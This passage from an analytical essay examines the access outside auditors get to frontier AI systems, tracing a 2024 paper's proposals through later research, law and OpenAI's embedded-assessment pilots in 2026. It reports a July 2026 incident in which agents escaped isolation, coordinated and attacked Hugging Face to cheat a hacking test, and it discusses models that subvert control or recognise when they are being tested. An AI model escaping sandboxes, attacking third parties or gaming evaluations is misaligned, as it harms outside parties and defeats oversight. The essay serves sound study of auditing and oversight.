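The legal safeguards come from financial auditing. Accounting firms train their staff in confidentiality and bind them with non-disclosure clauses. The terms of each engagement set out what auditors must keep confidential, and in the United States a public board sets common standards for registered auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires auditors to avoid conflicts of interest, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can act against those who exploit a client's information. These rules matter most for outside-the-box access, because an interface can stop an auditor from downloading weights but not from revealing a training method they have read about.

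*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a later proposal whose many authors include Casper, combines the physical and legal approaches. A developer might show its most sensitive information only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. If material is too sensitive even for that, the paper suggests that an AI system could analyse or summarise it, though the auditors would then have to trust its output.

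### Would auditors be as safe as employees?

Casper and colleagues think legal enforcement could reduce the risk of leaks from auditors to about the level posed by employees. They add that employees may be the greater risk in one respect, because AI companies hire one another's researchers, who take unwritten know-how with them. This is plausible, but they do not estimate either risk. They also doubt that, without outside legal structures, developers could enforce rules on visiting auditors as effectively as on their own staff. Those structures did not exist for AI in January 2024.

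Even if each auditor is no more likely to leak secrets than an employee, adding auditors can greatly increase the total risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 employees know a trade secret. Sharing it with ten auditors raises the risk of a leak by 1%. If only 50 employees can access the model's weights, giving the same ten auditors access raises that risk by 20%. An auditor who works for several developers could also carry secrets between them, and non-disclosure agreements do not deter someone who breaks into an auditor's account. Tlaie and Farrell warn that states and other skilled attackers might use remote evaluations to steal or manipulate a model, so they want several layers of protection.

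Bucknall and colleagues list what developers could lose. Weights are expensive to produce, and improvements in design and training help a company get more from the same computing power. Training data may include users' private information, which data-protection law restricts. Details of a model's safeguards could help people get round them. Developers may also want secrecy for reasons that deserve less sympathy, such as avoiding copyright claims over their training data or obscuring which version of a model they submitted for testing. A regulator who accepted every trade-secret claim would also protect this kind of secrecy.

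### Auditors have secrets as well

Auditors also want to keep some information from developers, and the original paper's safeguards do little to protect it. Bucknall and colleagues define the problem with sets. *P*_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and *R*_E is what the evaluator needs to know. *P*_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and *R*_M is what the owner needs to know. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem if *P*_M overlaps with *R*_E and *P*_E overlaps with *R*_M.

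The evaluator's main secret is the test. A developer who sees the questions could train on them, deliberately or not, and the score would be a poor measure of how the model handles new questions. Some tests, such as those for hacking ability, also contain dangerous information. Knowing only the test method can be enough to cheat. Volkswagen's cars used steering position, speed and other signs to detect official emissions tests, and adjusted their emission controls accordingly. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system, so it would not need such detection.

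The developer also has a reason to watch evaluators, because that is the easiest way to check that they are staying within the agreed limits and handling its secrets safely. When the test runs through the developer's own interface, evaluators have to take the developer's word that it isn't recording their questions. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of problems and held back their fully hidden set.

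Bucknall and colleagues criticise the 2024 paper for considering only the leaks that developers fear. All of its safeguards keep the model on the developer's servers, where the developer could observe the audit. In the mock-model proposal, the developer must read and approve the auditor's code before it runs. The criticism is fair, and Ben Bucknall knows the proposals well because he coauthored the 2024 paper and was one of the main contributors to its section on safeguards. Anthropic's offer of help has the same problem, since it depended on knowing METR's approach.

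The possible remedies were all immature in 2025. A neutral intermediary could see everything and tell each side only what it needs, if both sides trusted it and developers gave up some control. Cryptographic methods can prove facts about a model without revealing it, but the existing schemes assumed the developer could see the whole audit. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip whose contents the machine's operator cannot read, could in principle hide each side's secrets from the other. But the working demonstration ran only benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

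### What the authors recommend

Casper and colleagues formally conclude that auditors' access and methods should be disclosed, and that the level of access should match the scrutiny wanted. In discussing security and tools, they recommend that developers be able to object to a particular request from an auditor and have someone adjudicate the dispute. They also call for more investment in research on auditing tools and secure infrastructure. One example is the US National Deep Inference Facility, which could give auditors more resources.

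Disclosure is the easiest of the four to carry out, because it needs no new technology and reveals little about the model. Brundage and colleagues later proposed a scale of four assurance levels for matching access to scrutiny. Auditors at higher levels see more and take less on trust. They recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for advanced AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two are not yet feasible. The dispute process is still only an outline that doesn't specify who would rule or by what standard.

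Alongside the paper, the authors sent NIST, the US standards agency, a comment on white-box and outside-the-box audits. NIST had asked for advice on its duties under the 2023 executive order on AI. Its list of replies includes one from Carson Ezell dated 29 January 2024, which is probably this comment.

Casper and colleagues gave three reasons for acting soon. First, they expected few developers to offer the access needed for deeper audits unless the law required it. Such an audit could bring a developer credibility and useful diagnoses, but it might also expose weak performance or careless risk management and lead to bad publicity or lawsuits. Second, they thought query-only auditing could perpetuate itself. If outsiders can't practise deeper methods on leading systems, the methods stay weak, and their weakness becomes an argument against granting access. Third, a poor audit can be worse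 than none if it makes regulators or the public less vigilant.

The authors' evidence that companies were lobbying for query-only audits is weaker. It rests on Google's 2021 statement to the European Union, which they call unsubstantiated. The sentence they quote is about access to source code, not weights, activations or fine-tuning, and an auditor could have all three without the code.

### What access cannot fix

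An auditor with full access may still lack the money, computing power or expertise to use it. Finding faults in AI systems pays much less reliably than selling them, and the audits the authors knew of relied largely on private funding. Available tools are also inadequate for auditing the most advanced models.

Even a well-equipped audit can be too narrow. Early outside tests of GPT-4 concentrated on dangerous capabilities and did not appear to cover misinformation, discrimination or resistance to deliberate attacks. Audits that leave out under-represented groups may miss harms that those groups would recognise. A developer can also keep changing a system after an audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw the finding when those conditions no longer apply. They also want audits to cover whole companies as well as models,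 including each company's security and how it makes decisions about safety.

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also shop around for a lenient one, and auditors who compete for its business may become less demanding. Casper and colleagues point out that METR had close relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose details were not public. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms, and observe a waiting period when moving between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

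Regulation would not remove these pressures. Companies can comply for show, disclose selectively, fund favourable research, and help write the standards auditors judge them by. Casper and colleagues think AI audits are especially vulnerable to this because the standards are still unclear. A large developer might even decide who gets the privileged access that the authors call for, and use it to reward the auditors it prefers.

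## How has the paper been taken up, and what access do auditors now get?

Later research, often coauthored by Casper, has cited the paper and used its categories. Some auditors now see far more of a developer's work than outsiders did in January 2024, but the evidence links that change to a hacking incident in July 2026 and the promises companies made afterwards, not to the paper.

### Citations and borrowed categories

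A citation shows only that later researchers consider the paper part of the debate. Goyal and colleagues, for example, cite it for one of three positions on access. The other two are that auditors need at least black-box access and that the right level of access depends on the kind of research.

Using the paper's categories is a stronger form of uptake. In 2025 Leon Staufer and colleagues, including Casper, proposed "audit cards", a standard way of reporting the context of an evaluation. A card states the evaluators' level and type of access, which the 2024 paper had asked auditors to disclose. Goyal and colleagues also describe a classification by Jacob Charnock and colleagues. It keeps the black-, grey- and white-box levels, and adds what evaluators learn about a model's training data and safety measures and how long they have to test the model. Testing time can range from none before release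 to more than 20 business days. A longer period lets evaluators design their own tests and rerun those that go wrong, but it requires more resources from everyone involved.

Brundage and colleagues go further and make deep access to non-public information part of their definition of a frontier AI audit. (A frontier system is one within about a year of the most capable.) They want auditors to be able to examine a model's internals and training, review the company's allocation of computing power and its governance records, and interview its staff. This extends the 2024 idea of outside-the-box access, which covered information about a system, to include information about how the company runs.

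They also found that practice in January 2026 lagged well behind. Most outside assessments still relied on public information and products that anyone could use. Developers who shared more usually did so under individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely saw, and they could influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, similarly says that Apollo Research, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lack the time and model access they need for rigorous tests.

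Much of this uptake comes from the paper's authors. Casper and Bucknall both contributed to the Brundage proposal, although the proposal says its listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim. Later use of the categories therefore shows that a group of researchers kept developing the idea, but it is weaker evidence that the paper persuaded people who had disagreed.

### What the law requires

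Article 92 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a legal right to deep access. It lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through an API, an interface that lets software query the model, or through other technical means, including source code, despite Google's 2021 objection to source-code access. Auditors whom the Commission has not appointed cannot use this right. There is no reason to credit the paper with the provision, because EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023, the month before the preprint appeared.

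Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to using qualified independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, except in some cases, such as when they have searched and found nobody suitable.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but does not require them to use any. Goyal and colleagues note that proposed US federal legislation would require audits of frontier companies. For now, outside evaluators get their deepest access through agreements with developers.

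### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored so they could cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the only outside inquiry.

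Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether the agents concealed their actions. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered and added one of the questions. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company had investigated the incident itself.

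The investigators saw about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning, along with some 1.2 million entries from the message board. According to Redwood Research, which published the same report, the investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers could not query that model either.

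Outside evaluators at the start of 2024 usually had the reverse, with many queries and few documents. The records were probably more useful than queries would have been for reconstructing what had happened. Queries would have helped show whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances, a question the agreement excluded.

More data led the investigators to revise their report substantially. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had thought was a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name.

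The three investigators could not read all the records in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR acknowledges that this model made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled the investigators without their noticing. The short time and the reliance on this model made full access to the records less useful.

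OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the inquiry. The private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim quotations in the public one. METR says that, apart from cases marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it valued that use at about $400,000.

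METR also says that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An auditor with a legal right to investigate would have less reason to worry about this. Goyal and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 did not even require the incident to be reported, because it defines reportable incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

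### The September pledges

In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies called for pacing the development of the most advanced models, with embedded evaluators as a first step. Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators and give them access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September.

Outside experts quickly set out what would make the promise worthwhile. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September with Charnock as first author and Casper among his coauthors, recommended starting at once by assessing how a developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. Assessments would run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising serious concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles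 for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators try to verify or refute the developer's specific safety claims. It warned that the arrangement might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the 2024 paper as earlier work arguing that testing only the final version of a model is insufficient. Apollo gives three reasons. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested.

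The Hugging Face incident fits the first reason well. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a test of final versions before release would never have included it. But Apollo, whose staff helped to write the paper, takes the argument further than the paper does. Casper and colleagues argue mainly about how deeply auditors can look, and remark only briefly, in an appendix, on the timing of audits.

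### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table summarizes the terms that OpenAI and the assessors made public.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training; relevant training data, test results and monitoring records; some researchers |
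| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the model's internals | Interpretability researchers working inside OpenAI |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the model learns from rewards | Versions of the model saved during the run; transcripts and monitoring records from it |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; unedited reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

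This is much more access than the group that became METR got for GPT-4 in 2023. No law required the arrangement, although Casper and colleagues had expected few developers to offer such access voluntarily. Most of the gain is in outside-the-box access and the chance to query models the public cannot use. Only Goodfire's assignment centres on white-box analysis, and it looks the least like an audit, because its findings are meant primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares it to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

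The most detailed terms appear in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff, pays for computing and supplies the devices they use on site. Transluce can ask for more access as the work proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives, and finally to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of management but still part of OpenAI's structure. The 2024 paper had left open who should rule on such disputes.

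The agreements also limit what the public will learn. The board committee receives the full findings, but OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. The last restriction is awkward after an incident in which an internal model caused most of the damage.

Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information but not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Both groups can tell readers when such limits affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential to the arrangement. The right puts into practice the 2024 paper's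 advice on disclosure.

### Was this what the company had promised?

OpenAI's critics did not think so, and Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

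Her complaint matters because an assessor who can request only documents they already know about may never learn of a problem that nobody wrote up. Conversations with staff help to reveal such problems. Approved lists also make it harder for a worried employee to approach an assessor discreetly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can seek official statements about things they have learned informally.

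Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot programme and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, but he agreed that it fell short of Altman's September pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under an accord with the White House and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that they satisfied the accord, but he took the omission as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from the pledge. He hoped the pilot would lead to something stronger.

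By early December, Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo, one of the assessors, had publicly complained that OpenAI had reduced the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

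The November announcement gave Apollo four claims to test: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests did not bring out such behaviour, that it had not happened during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If Meinke's description is right, Apollo could examine only part of the first claim and would have little basis for judging the third. The published terms offer access to "selected" models and "relevant" data, which could be read narrowly, so they do not settle who is right. Apollo can still report which questions it was unable to assess, so readers should at least be able to see if its scope was narrow.
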